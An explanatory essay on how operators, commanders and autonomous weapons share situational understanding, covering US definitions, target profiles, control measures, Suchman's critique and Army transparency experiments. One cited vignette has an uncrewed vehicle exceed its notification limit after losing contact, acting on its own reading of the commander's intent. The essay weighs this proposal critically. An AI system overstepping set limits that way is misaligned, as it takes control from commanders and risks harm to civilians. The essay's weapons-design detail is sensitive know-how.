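# How human operators and autonomous weapons share an understanding of the situation

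## What has to be understood, and by whom

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. People still decide to use it and tell it where to search and what to treat as a target. In many cases they also watch it over a radio link and can call it off. They know the purpose of the mission and what the law forbids. The weapon has sensors near the target and software that classifies what they detect. Whether an attack turns out as people intended depends on how much of this information passes between them and the weapon, and on how they interpret what reaches them.

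In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas (2022) notes that the great majority of the available work on how operators and machines exchange information concerns automation, because that field is much older. Automated machines behave in a fixed and predictable way. She still draws on this work because operators often cannot see where automation ends and autonomy begins.

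### The US categories

Governments have argued for more than a decade over how to define an autonomous weapon. The most widely used definitions come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09 for short. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days; the definitions that follow are from the 2023 text. They depend on who selects the target, where selecting means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack.

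An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, a capability that is older than the present debate. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, flies over an area, detects enemy radar transmitters and destroys them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) classes it as "arguably" autonomous under the US definition.

A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It may find and track candidates, rank the selected targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600, a small flying munition, could keep chasing a target after losing contact with the operator, but the operator had chosen that target and flown the weapon most of the way. "Fire and forget" missiles that lock on only after launch also count as semi-autonomous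 if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker, when it switches on, will have only the selected targets in view. The classification of such a missile therefore depends partly on how well its crew understands the situation in the target area.

Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that select and attack targets by themselves but are designed to let an operator stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. Ships and bases use them against missiles that arrive too fast, or too many at once, for a crew to approve each shot. The US Navy's Aegis air-defence system has such a mode. The label can mislead people about how a weapon is used. Anduril, a US defence company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", which would put them in this category, but according to Just Security, its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must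 approve every attack. The drones are thus reportedly used as semi-autonomous weapons, although they have the technical means to act alone.

The terms "on the loop" and "in the loop" (where a person must approve each attack) are common in public debate but are not official. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that "human in the loop" never appears in US defence policy. The directive instead asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), has lacked a clear definition.

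### A munition near a village

A loitering munition is a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. A commander might send one to search farmland near a village for armoured vehicles while a remote operator follows it on a screen. The operator can call off an attack as long as the radio link holds, but hills or enemy jamming may break it at any moment.

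By the US definitions this is an autonomous weapon. "Armoured vehicles" is a class of objects, and U.S. Department of Defense policy does not count a class, or even a particular model of tank, as a specific target group. The same aircraft would have been semi-autonomous if the operator had picked out one column of tanks on a reconnaissance picture and sent the munition against that column. It is less clear how long it would have remained so. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a swarm of drones sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The formation the operator chose no longer exists, and the directive does not specify whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one.

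The operator of an operator-supervised weapon must be able to stop an attack even when the system fails, and the directive lists degraded communications among the causes of failure. A munition that keeps attacking after losing its link to the operator therefore fits the supervised category badly, however good its screen and abort button are, and much worse than one that breaks off the attack.

### Surroundings and weapon

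The operator's grasp of what is going on is called situation awareness. The standard account comes from Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, who in 1995 divided situation awareness into three levels. Puscas illustrates them with a tactical commander. At level 1, perception, the commander knows the locations, types and capabilities of enemy and friendly forces. At level 2, comprehension, the commander understands what these data mean, for instance how the appearance of several enemy aircraft affects the plan. At level 3, projection, the commander can tell how and where those aircraft are likely to attack, and so can choose a response.

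Each level depends on the one below, and a person can fail at any of them. An operator may see every symbol on the screen and not realise that two of them together indicate a problem. Stress, high workload, frequent task switching, poor sensors and badly designed displays all reduce awareness.

The operator of an autonomous weapon must be aware of both the surroundings and the weapon itself. A pilot also has to watch both the world outside and the aircraft's instruments, but an aircraft under manual control does not choose targets. In the village example, the operator might know the following when the munition finds its first candidate.

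| | The surroundings | The munition |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Two tracked vehicles stand beside a barn, and people are walking along the road | The software has labelled one vehicle a target; power remains for ten minutes |
| Comprehension | The vehicles are farm machines, and the people live in the village | The label is wrong, because the software matched the tracks and the bulk |
| Projection | The people will reach the barn within a few minutes | The munition will dive at the barn unless someone stops it |

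The operator needs knowledge from both columns to prevent the strike. An operator with only the left-hand column would know that nothing there should be attacked and would see no reason to act. With only the first row of the right-hand column, the operator would see a target and a working weapon.

For the weapon's side, Puscas uses three properties from 2014 work by Matthew Johnson and colleagues. Observability means the operator can monitor the weapon's status, predictability means the operator can understand how it behaves, and directability means the operator can influence it. A weapon may have one of these without the others. For example, a munition may be observable because it streams video to the operator, yet ignore commands and behave in ways the operator can't understand.

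To predict what a machine will do, an operator needs a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves and where it fails, as well as a readout of its present state. Suppose a burnt-out tank stands in the field. An operator who thinks the munition recognises vehicles by their shape will expect it to attack the wreck, while one who thinks it detects engine heat will expect it to fly on, even if both are looking at the same screen. They need to know the munition's target profile, the set of sensed features that it treats as marking a target, and they have to learn this in training because the screen doesn't show it. Puscas calls a good mental model, built before use, a fundamental requirement for working with an autonomous weapon. If the weapon relies on machine learning, she adds, the operator also has to understand how its behaviour is likely to change over time, since a mental model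 that was once accurate may go out of date.

Situational understanding is the wider term, covering both awareness of the situation and a grasp of how the weapon perceives it and will act in it.

### Operator and commander

At least two people need to understand the situation, and each needs a different understanding of it. The operator runs or supervises the weapon. The commander authorises its use and sets its task, often from another place and without seeing the operator's screen.

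The commander near the village may know that a relief convoy is due on the road at noon, that a friendly patrol moved up overnight, and that the intelligence about the armoured vehicles is a day old. None of that shows on the munition's display. The operator may know that the picture has been breaking up behind the ridge, or that the software mistook a combine harvester for a tank last week. If neither tells the other, the commander sets a task that the munition cannot carry out safely, and the operator supervises it without knowing what to watch for.

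In research on teams, as Puscas summarises it, each member needs to be aware of what their own responsibilities involve, but not of everything, and members can develop a shared awareness where their goals overlap. For the operator and the commander, the overlap includes the purpose of the attack, its limits, and the weapon's known weaknesses. The U.S. Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend" to target. Under that definition, a munition that performs exactly to specification can still produce an unintended engagement if the specification failed to capture what the commander meant.

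### The exchange as a cycle

Information passes between people and the weapon in a cycle. The commander sets a task, and the operator turns it into settings such as the boundary of the search area, a time limit and a target profile. The munition's software compares what its sensors register with the profile, then sends back a picture, a label, a position and perhaps a score for how well the object matches. A person judges this report against everything else they know, then either intervenes or does not. The cycle starts again with the munition's next pass.

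Puscas describes a small version of this loop at the interface, the screens and controls through which an operator and a weapon exchange information. The operator enters a target's coordinates, and the system returns its own coordinates and an assessment, for example of the likely collateral damage. If the two sets of coordinates differ, the operator can see before any attack that the system's picture of the situation doesn't match their own.

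The effect of an operator's inaction depends on the type of weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon does not attack until the operator has selected a target, so an operator who hesitates before then has in effect withheld the attack. An operator-supervised weapon attacks unless the operator stops it, whether the operator is hesitating, distracted or knowingly consenting. If the log records no intervention, nobody can tell from it which of these was the reason.

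When the link fails, the operator no longer receives the report and can no longer intervene, so the instruction is the only human control left. Puscas cites a 2020 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross that lists three practical means of control: limits on the weapon, such as the type of target; limits on where people use it; and supervision during use. If the link breaks over the village, supervision ends but the limits remain. The person who drew the search area must therefore have drawn it well enough for the munition to operate unsupervised.

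### What passes between a person and a machine

When a commander briefs an operator, both can understand the purpose of the mission. An operator who knows that the aim is to keep tanks away from a bridge can work out that a tank is no longer a target if its crew is standing beside it with their hands raised. The munition receives only the settings. It holds data and rules but may not understand anything. If no sensor registers raised hands and no rule mentions them, the surrender will not change what the munition does.

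In the other direction, the munition sends data that the operator has to interpret. Endsley's levels help to locate the gap. Software performs part of perception when it detects objects, and part of projection when it extends a vehicle's track forward. Comprehension means relating what is there to what people are trying to achieve, and for this the munition has only its comparison with the target profile. Engineers say that a weapon "perceives" or "intends" as convenient shorthand for sensor processing and the next step in a program.

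Researchers and states disagree about how far to take such language. Puscas describes a growing body of design research in which people and AI systems are treated as teammates with a shared goal, and researchers study what information each must give the other. The states that debate autonomous weapons at the United Nations rejected anthropomorphic language in the guiding principles they adopted in 2019. The teaming researchers have a point about design, because an interface should show what the machine will do next whether or not machines have minds. But an operator who thinks of the munition as a colleague may expect it to notice what a colleague would notice. A more modest definition of shared understanding avoids the question of machine minds. Under this definition, people and a weapon share an understanding to the extent that the weapon's data and rules lead it to act as the people intend,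 and the people can predict when it will not.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

No operator can check everything a weapon reports, so the operator has to take some of its output on trust. Trust is a person's expectation that a system will do what is needed in an uncertain situation, while trustworthiness is how well the system actually performs in the conditions of use. A munition that reliably identifies tanks on open ground in summer may do badly in snow, which would make it less trustworthy there even if its operators trusted it as much as before.

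Reliance is what the person does with the system, such as accepting, checking or overriding its output. Reliance may not match trust, so researchers measure the two separately. An operator watching a dozen munitions may half disbelieve the software's labels but accept them because she has no time to check. Another may trust the software completely and still check every label because his orders require it.

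Overtrust is trusting a system more than its capabilities justify. Undertrust is trusting it less than they justify, which leads people to ignore or switch off a machine that would have helped them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, as when the operator sees a barn, a farmyard and a parked harvester but still accepts the label "armoured vehicle". Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness and changes as that trustworthiness changes. Calibrated trust would mean that the operator above the village trusts the munition less on the morning the snow arrives, before it has made its first mistake.

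## How people tell a weapon what to attack and what to avoid

A gun crew fires at a particular place at a particular moment because someone has worked out that the target is there. The user of an autonomous weapon instead describes the target, and the weapon attacks wherever and whenever its sensors register something that fits the description. *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper from Article 36, a British group that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, calls the first approach "applying force to a 'where and when'" and the second applying force to a "what".

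An autonomous weapon's target description has to replace much of the work people do when they select targets. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes how NATO staffs choose targets for planned attacks. They start with a large pool of candidates and narrow it in stages, checking the intelligence, the law and the commander's priorities. The crew must still confirm before firing that the object in front of them is the approved target. With an autonomous weapon, the operator chooses a category of target, and the weapon finds members of it by comparing sensor data with a stored profile. That comparison replaces the crew's final check.

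Suppose the commander near the village wants to keep enemy armour from reaching a bridge. The loitering munition can test only temperatures, shapes, coordinates and the time, so the operator has to translate the commander's goal into settings for these, and each setting leaves out part of that goal.

### The target profile

A pressure mine has about the simplest target profile possible. In Article 36's examples, an anti-personnel mine explodes under more than 10 kg and an anti-vehicle mine under more than 150 kg. The designers of the anti-personnel mine intended it for enemy soldiers, but its spring responds to weight, so a child or a goat also sets it off. Other weapons use heat and shape, sound or radar reflections. They also have a gap between what the designer intended and what the sensor registers, though it can be much smaller. For example, a system tuned to the sound of individual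 enemy ships will match very little else.

Narrowing a profile can make a weapon miss valid targets. A munition that accepts only the heat pattern of one model of tank may pass over that tank when its engine is cold. A cruder profile matches more tanks, but also more objects that aren't tanks. Article 36 considers a system that reacts to the heat of vehicle engines in general. If such a system can attack only once, its chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are around. For example, if three tanks and nine tractors are in the fields, all warm and all equally likely to come into view first, the chance is one in four.

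The commander therefore needs to know everything that fits the profile, including things nobody wants to hit. That knowledge has to come from testing. The paper points out that it would be wrong to test an engine-heat sensor only on armoured vehicles and then tell commanders that it targets only armoured vehicles. With machine learning, testers may struggle to list everything that fits the profile, because a trained classifier can identify an object as a tank even if it doesn't look like one to a person. If the profile also changes during the mission, the weapon is no longer using the one the commander approved.

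### Area, time and number of attacks

The search area is a shape on a map, and the munition checks whether coordinates fall inside it. The commander may have drawn the boundary where it is because a friendly patrol is beyond the ridge, but the munition has only the boundary, not the reason for it. If the patrol crosses the ridge, the boundary no longer protects it. The check also relies on the munition's estimate of its own position, which an enemy may be able to falsify with fake satellite signals. Blast and fragments can travel past the boundary, so the operator has to draw it far enough from the houses to allow for them.

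When commanders set a time limit, they are often thinking of an event. "Until the relief convoy gets here" becomes "until 11:45". A weapon can measure time very reliably, but this limit protects the convoy only if it doesn't arrive early. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) is the joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that Puscas cites. It treats duration and movement as closely linked, because a weapon that roams farther and for longer meets more situations that its users did not foresee. It suggests compensating for a long flight with a narrower target profile and a smaller area.

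A munition that destroys itself on its target can attack only once. A swarm, or a drone with several warheads, needs a counter to limit its attacks. Once the lead tanks are burning and the rest of the column has turned back, another strike may do nothing to protect the bridge, but the counter will still allow it if the weapon has attacks left. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes the related legal point that the military advantage of destroying identical objects changes as the wider battle does. It also cites a precedent for a numerical cap. To be exempt from the treaty ban on cluster munitions, a weapon must, among other things, carry no more than nine submunitions, and each of them must be built to find and attack just one object.

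### What to leave alone, and when to stop

Operators can also load a no-strike list before launch. Boulanin and colleagues suggest marking schools, hospitals and areas where civilians are likely to be. The munition then checks whether a possible target is inside a marked zone. This check doesn't protect sites missing from the list, such as a clinic that moved into a barn the night before.

Participants in the international debate have suggested that the weapon might recognise protected things and spare them, for example by holding fire when it detects an ambulance. Article 36 objects that the law presumes things to be civilian unless there is evidence otherwise. Software that spares only what it recognises as protected reverses this presumption and leaves civilians to make themselves recognisable. Enemy troops would also have a reason to paint red crosses on their trucks. The objection is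 weaker if operators add the recogniser to other limits instead of replacing them with it, because it can then only cancel attacks that the weapon would otherwise have made. But a commander who counts on it may draw the search area less carefully.

Abort conditions determine when a weapon ends its attack. It might shut down, destroy itself or fly back to a set area if it strays over the boundary or malfunctions. Each condition needs a trigger that the weapon can measure, such as a low battery or thirty seconds without a signal. A commander can tell a human crew to call off the attack if something looks wrong, but that instruction gives a weapon nothing to measure. Setting the rule for a lost signal is difficult because the enemy can use a jammer to defeat a weapon that breaks off whenever the signal drops, but nobody can stop one that carries on.

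The ICRC wants weapons that users cannot monitor and deactivate in time to have a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism. It also wants a backup that ends autonomous operation once the weapon no longer serves the military purpose for which it was launched. Because no sensor can detect whether the weapon still serves that purpose, the backup will usually have to be a timer.

### Three kinds of control

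Boulanin and colleagues classify all these settings as control over the weapon's parameters of use, which also covers the size and type of its warhead. They describe two other kinds of control.

Control over the environment means changing the area where the weapon is used rather than the weapon itself. Navies declare exclusion zones and warn off civilian ships and aircraft, and armies fence mined ground and put up signs. Control through human–machine interaction means that an operator watches the weapon and can veto an attack or switch the weapon off. How well this works depends on what the display shows and on the delay between the operator's decision and the weapon's response, which can range from milliseconds to minutes.

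Strength in one kind of control can partly make up for weakness in another. On the open sea, a ship's crew can warn others away and keep watch, and few other objects match the profile of an incoming missile. Nobody can fence off the farmland around the village, because the villagers need to reach their fields. The hills may also cut the radio link, so most of the control there has to come from the target profile, the boundary and the time limit. Landmines show the danger of relying on one kind of control alone. Nobody can supervise a buried mine, so armies relied on fences and signs. These did too little to protect civilians, and in 1997 most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines.

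The scheme draws on a review of existing weapons and a two-day workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, which included exercises on fictional but realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. The exercises found no single combination of controls that would suit every situation. The paper concludes that weapons used against people are likely to need supervision or remote control in all circumstances, while supervision might be unnecessary in a few narrow cases for weapons used against objects. The scheme is a useful list of sources of control, but it doesn't quantify them, so a commander can't use it to work out how many more minutes a weapon could fly unsupervised if it had a narrower target profile.

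### Suchman's argument

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI and human–machine interaction for decades, doubts that any settings can close the gap. *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman, 2016), her briefing paper for a United Nations meeting, covers weapons that select people, or vehicles and buildings with people in them, as targets. It excludes defensive systems that respond to unambiguous signals from an uninhabited device, such as an incoming missile. Her definition of situational awareness includes judging how a rule applies to the case at hand, as well as knowing what is where.

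1. Military rules need interpretation. No order can describe every situation in advance, so a soldier has to judge on the spot whether the facts match the rule. Suchman regards this openness as a strength, because it allows a general order to work in circumstances that its author never imagined.
2. The law presupposes this ability without specifying it. The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants, but the 1949 Geneva Convention appeals to common sense, and the 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant.
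3. Machines need it specified. Before a program can act on its own, its designers must set out unambiguously the conditions under which it should act.
4. Nobody has managed to specify it. Suchman saw no evidence of progress, and thought the problem was probably unsolvable.

It follows, she argues, that weapons which select human targets on their own cannot comply with the law, and that states should prohibit them.

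The claims about soldiers and the law are hard to dispute, but the claims about machines are less convincing than they once were. A trained classifier derives the conditions it applies from examples, so engineers do not write them out. Suchman anticipated this objection and replied that learning systems still depend on data in formats that somebody has specified. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues illustrated the limits of computer vision with a photograph of Barack Obama playing a prank, because software could detect the smiles but not explain them. General-purpose AI models can now explain pictures like this, so the argument from lack of progress is much weaker.

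Another part of Suchman's case has held up better. It relies on a distinction made by David Parnas, a computer scientist who criticised the US missile defence programme of the 1980s, between software that correctly carries out its specification and software that works in the conditions it is used in. Simulations can show that software meets its specification, but showing that it works in practice takes repeated trials in conditions close to those of real use, and in war an opponent tries to change those conditions. A model's performance on photographs is weak evidence of how it will perform in a smoky field where someone is trying to fool the camera. A small munition also has much less computing power on board than a headquarters has.

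### Narrow targets and empty areas

A practical reply to Suchman is that little is left to interpret if a weapon attacks only things that are always military, in places with no civilians. She accepts that autonomous systems can be reliable to the extent that people can specify and stabilise their surroundings, but denies that combat allows this.

People have managed to simplify the surroundings in some kinds of combat, above all in the air and at sea, so the denial is too strong as a general statement. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or kept out, and almost always with a human supervisor. Mines are the main exception to this pattern.

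How well a target profile distinguishes lawful targets from civilian objects depends on the kind of target. The ICRC separates objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, from those that become military through their use, purpose or location. A profile based on the sonar signature and shape of an enemy submarine is unlikely to match a merchant ship, but a profile for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over will also match the same kind of truck carrying fleeing civilians. A requisitioned truck is a lawful target only while it is doing military work, and it may look and sound the same before and after.

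Tanks are an intermediate case. They are military by nature, but they have crews, and Suchman counts occupied vehicles as human targets. A crew can surrender, and the ICRC notes that a soldier laying down a weapon and raising both hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it and fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk. A narrow target profile makes these situations rarer but doesn't make the weapon better at handling them.

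### How information ages after launch

An area is known to be empty only as of the last time someone looked. A simple calculation, using illustrative numbers that do not come from any operation, shows how quickly that knowledge can become unreliable.

Suppose the search area was empty at the last look, and civilians enter it at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate of one every 20 minutes. The chance that someone enters in any given minute is then about 1 in 20, so the chance that nobody does is about 95%. The chance that nobody enters in five minutes is about 0.95⁵, or 77%. Repeating this calculation with ever shorter intervals gives the exact chance that nobody has entered after *t* minutes, which is exp(−*t*/20).

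The chance is about 78% after 5 minutes, 50% after 14 minutes and 22% after 30 minutes. A commander who required 95% would have about one minute.

The elapsed time counts from the last look at the area, which may be well before launch. If the reconnaissance picture was ten minutes old at launch and the flight takes five minutes, the chance that no visitor has entered since the picture was taken is down to 47%. If a larger search area drew twice as many visitors, the chance after five minutes would be 61% instead of 78%. An operator with a live view of the whole area resets the elapsed time with every look, until the link breaks.

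Real arrivals are seldom random and independent. Families flee together, farmers go out at dawn, and shelling can force a whole village to flee within minutes. An average taken on a quiet morning may be useless by the afternoon.

The ICRC holds that when users activate a weapon, they must judge every strike it might make, anywhere in the area and at any time until it switches off, allowing for foreseeable changes. It thinks they can do this only under strict limits. Sari argues that nobody can finish verifying a target at activation, because the duty to verify applies to the actual object attacked, which the weapon hasn't found yet. Both positions give operators reason to keep the flight short and use up-to-date information.

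### Meaningful Human Command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose giving the machine the commander's purpose as well as a set of limits. They borrow from mission command, a doctrine in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, set the acceptable risk, and let them choose the method. Their approach would replace "meaningful human control", a widely used standard that they take to require direct oversight and the ability to intervene. They argue that such oversight needs a radio link that the enemy can attack, and that it sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy attractive.

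A fictional vignette about an uncrewed ground vehicle illustrates the idea. A soldier is badly wounded, and the threat of anti-aircraft fire rules out evacuation by air. The commander gives the vehicle a spoken order to take the casualty to surgery, and its software offers three routes. The commander picks the partly covered one and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if its risk of detection rises above normal limits. If a deviation would add more than 5% to the expected travel time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

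On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2–3% to the journey, which is within its limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message that doesn't get through, and takes the detour anyway because its software calculates that this best serves the commander's intent. Partway round, the link returns and the commander approves the detour, and the casualty reaches the field hospital.

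The vignette makes the idea easy to follow, but it is not a trial. The vehicle, the fallen tree, the brief loss of contact and the commander's approval are all invented, and nobody has measured how often such a machine would guess wrong. The paper nevertheless uses the vignette, along with a literature review, to revise R. J. Bunker's 2020 assessment of how well machines fit mission command. It changes Bunker's answer for commander's intent from "Yes and No" to "Yes".

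The vehicle's task was also to carry a patient. The munition over the village would be doing the equivalent if it left its search area because its software calculated that the commander would have agreed. If the calculation were wrong, the people harmed would have had no part in the mission.

Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that a real mission would need the commander's intent, the constraints and the available actions in a form that a machine can process. Suchman thinks this translation is impossible for the choice of human targets, but in the vignette somebody has already done it. The order itself is easier to put to use because a program can test its 5% threshold. It lacks an instruction for what to do when the report cannot get through, but a commander could add one before the vehicle sets off.

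## How a weapon shows people what it perceives and intends

The operator above the village sees the field only on a screen. The picture reaches her through the munition's camera, its classifier (the software that assigns labels), the radio link and the display, and information can be lost at each step.

### From sensor to screen

Suppose a heat camera's image is 640 pixels wide and covers a 200-metre strip of farmland, so each pixel covers about 30 centimetres. A seven-metre vehicle appears 22 pixels long, while a person standing beside it is less than two pixels wide, and a person behind a barn wall doesn't appear.

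The classifier reduces these pixels to a box, a label and a score. It can assign only the labels its designers gave it, so it may label a combine harvester as a truck or a tank. To keep the screen readable, the software usually drops objects that score below a threshold. If the threshold is 50% and a figure half hidden by a hedge scores 40%, no box appears, and the operator's map looks the same as it would if nobody were there.

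An object missing from the map is harder for an operator to notice than a mislabeled one, because a label gives the operator something to question. An empty patch of map may mean that the camera covered the ground and nobody was there, that the classifier missed someone, or that the camera never pointed there. Designers can reduce the ambiguity by shading the ground the camera has covered and marking how long ago it was covered, but the shading won't reveal a person the classifier missed.

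The radio link has limited capacity, so software compresses the video before sending it, which often removes small, faint details. The link also adds delay. If the picture arrives two seconds late, a truck moving at 36 km/h is already 20 metres from where the screen shows it, and the operator's abort command takes more time to travel back. If the video freezes, the operator can mistake it for a calm scene unless the display shows the time of the last picture.

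The screen often shows a symbol in place of the evidence behind it. A red diamond looks the same whether it is based on ten seconds of clear video or one glimpse through smoke. If two vehicles pass behind a barn and the tracking software mixes them up when they come out, the diamond moves to the wrong vehicle, and its appearance doesn't change to show that the identification is less certain.

Puscas reports that many experts in cognitive systems engineering doubt that a simpler display would help, because they think it hides a weapon's complexity from the user without reducing it. The 2012 version of the US directive required interfaces that trained operators could readily understand and that gave "traceable feedback on system status", but it left designers to decide what that feedback should include.

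### The Army's transparency model

The US Army Research Laboratory's *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci et al., 2014) covers intelligent machines in general. It defines transparency as the quality of an interface that lets an operator understand a machine's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Its model, SAT, sets out what the machine must disclose to support each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

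- Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions.
- Level 2 covers its reasons, including the constraints that the software took into account.
- Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts, how likely they are, and the uncertainty in those predictions.

The model does not specify a screen layout. For the munition that has just labelled a farm machine as a target, the three levels might look like this.

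| Level | What the operator's screen would show |
|---|---|
| 1. State and goals | Searching for armoured vehicles until 11:45. Power for ten minutes. Object 1, beside the barn, labelled "armoured vehicle". Planned action: dive at object 1 in 40 seconds. |
| 2. Reasons | Matched: tracks, length, warm engine. Not found: turret, gun. Inside the search area and outside all no-strike zones. Object 2 passed over because its engine is cold. |
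| 3. Outcomes and uncertainty | Impact beside the barn wall at 11:32:40, give or take five metres. Four people on the road will be within 30 metres by then. Last moment to abort: 11:32:35. Other vehicle types match almost as well. |

Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues say a display may not need all of theirs. They suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and the projected outcome may be enough for a decision. Omitting the second row would be risky here, because an operator who saw only the first and third would learn that the munition was about to hit a tank near some people, but not that nobody had found a turret. She might accept the risk to those people for the sake of hitting a tank.

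Even the full display can report a missing turret only if the designers built the software to look for one, and it shows the line about four people only if the classifier has detected them. If the classifier missed them, level 3 would predict an empty blast area.

Chen and colleagues also warn against judging a display by how much trust it produces. They do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because a display that reveals an unreliable machine should lower trust. They classify operators' decisions the way engineers classify a detector's results. Accepting correct advice is a hit, accepting wrong advice is a false alarm, overriding wrong advice is a correct rejection, and overriding correct advice is a miss. A good display should produce more hits and correct rejections, so an experiment can test it fully only if the machine is sometimes wrong.

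### The Autonomous Squad Member experiment

The laboratory tried out the model on a simulated ground robot that travels with an infantry squad. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 45 college students to three groups of 15. Each student watched a small vehicle icon move along a fixed route through six scenarios and answered questions about it.

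The first group saw four icons that turned green, yellow or red to show the state of the robot's perception, battery, mechanics and communications. The second group also saw why the robot's resources changed, through coloured zones on the map that marked shelling, jamming and difficult ground, or their favourable counterparts. The third group saw all this plus a second set of icons showing the robot's predicted condition at the end of the route, and their zones varied in opacity with the certainty of the information.

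The researchers measured awareness by stopping each scenario and asking questions such as which resources had last fallen. They measured trust with three questionnaires and workload with two, including NASA's Task Load Index, on which people rate demands such as mental effort and time pressure.

| Measure | Status only | With reasons | With predictions and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, four questions every group could answer | 78% | 78% | 76% |
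| Correct answers to "Why were the resources reduced?" | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Trust before and after (scale from 11 to 77) | 54.6, then 52.7 | 57.2, then 60.7 | 61.5, then 60.1 |
| Workload (scale from 0 to 100) | 38 | 37 | 41 |

The large gap in the second row is less impressive than it looks because the first group's screen never showed the hazards, so those students could not work out the answer. Boyce and colleagues left that question out of the three-way comparison. On the four questions that every group could answer, the groups differed when all the scores were tested together (p = 0.014), but no two groups differed significantly on any single question after correction for multiple comparisons. The second and third groups did not differ on the wider set of questions that both could answer. Boyce and colleagues count these results as partial support for their hypothesis that awareness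 rises with each level, which is generous given that the averages are within three points of each other.

Trust rose only in the group that saw reasons. The change in trust differed between the groups on one questionnaire (p = 0.045), though again no two groups differed significantly when compared directly. A second questionnaire showed no such difference. On the third, which students filled in only at the end, both groups with extra information gave higher ratings than the group without. Workload did not differ significantly on either measure.

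Afterwards the researchers asked which parts of the display the students had used or found useful. In the third group, 12 of the 15 named the current status icons, but none named the predictions or the uncertainty markings, the features that distinguished their display. Boyce and colleagues describe the study as better suited as a pilot, and it does not establish whether the students' trust matched how well the robot performed.

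### Later experiments

The second squad-member experiment was more encouraging. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, had 60 people look for threats in a virtual landscape while monitoring the robot, and each person used four versions of the display. Participants had greater situation awareness and trust with the more transparent versions, and their workload did not change. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of the Army work, people better understood the robot's reasons and predicted its future state when the display included projections, but showing uncertainty as well gave no further benefit.

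Uncertainty did help in a planning task where software recommended which uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. The software was sometimes wrong, so the experimenters could see whether people rejected bad advice. In a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, which the 2018 review describes, college students accepted correct plans and rejected wrong ones most reliably when the display covered all three levels, and they took no longer to decide. When Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with uncertainty as a separate step, students again performed best with the most information, but they were slower.

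The extra seconds matter more when a munition is diving than when a planner is working at a desk. A 2014 study by Helldin and colleagues, also summarised in the review, tested a task closer to the munition operator's, in which people classified targets with the help of an automatic classifier. Information about the accuracy of the sensors and the uncertainty of the result improved people's trust and helped them classify more targets correctly, but it also slowed their decisions and increased their workload.

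More information has also made people perform worse. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied complacency in people using RoboLeader, a program that suggests route changes for a convoy of robotic vehicles. Some messages only recommended a change. Others added the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third kind gave both the reason and the age of the information, such as one hour. In the first experiment, adding the reason made people less complacent and better at choosing routes. When the messages also gave the age, people did about as badly as those given no reason, but reported more trust than those given the reason alone.

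This result is awkward because an operator needs to know the age of a report to judge whether a search area is still empty. The 2018 review suggests that the age was hard to interpret, since fog reported an hour ago may have lifted or may still be there. A display that showed what the age implied, for example by fading each area as the last look at it grew older, might avoid the problem, but the experiment did not test one. In a second experiment, where people had information about both routes, explanations harmed the performance of those prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else.

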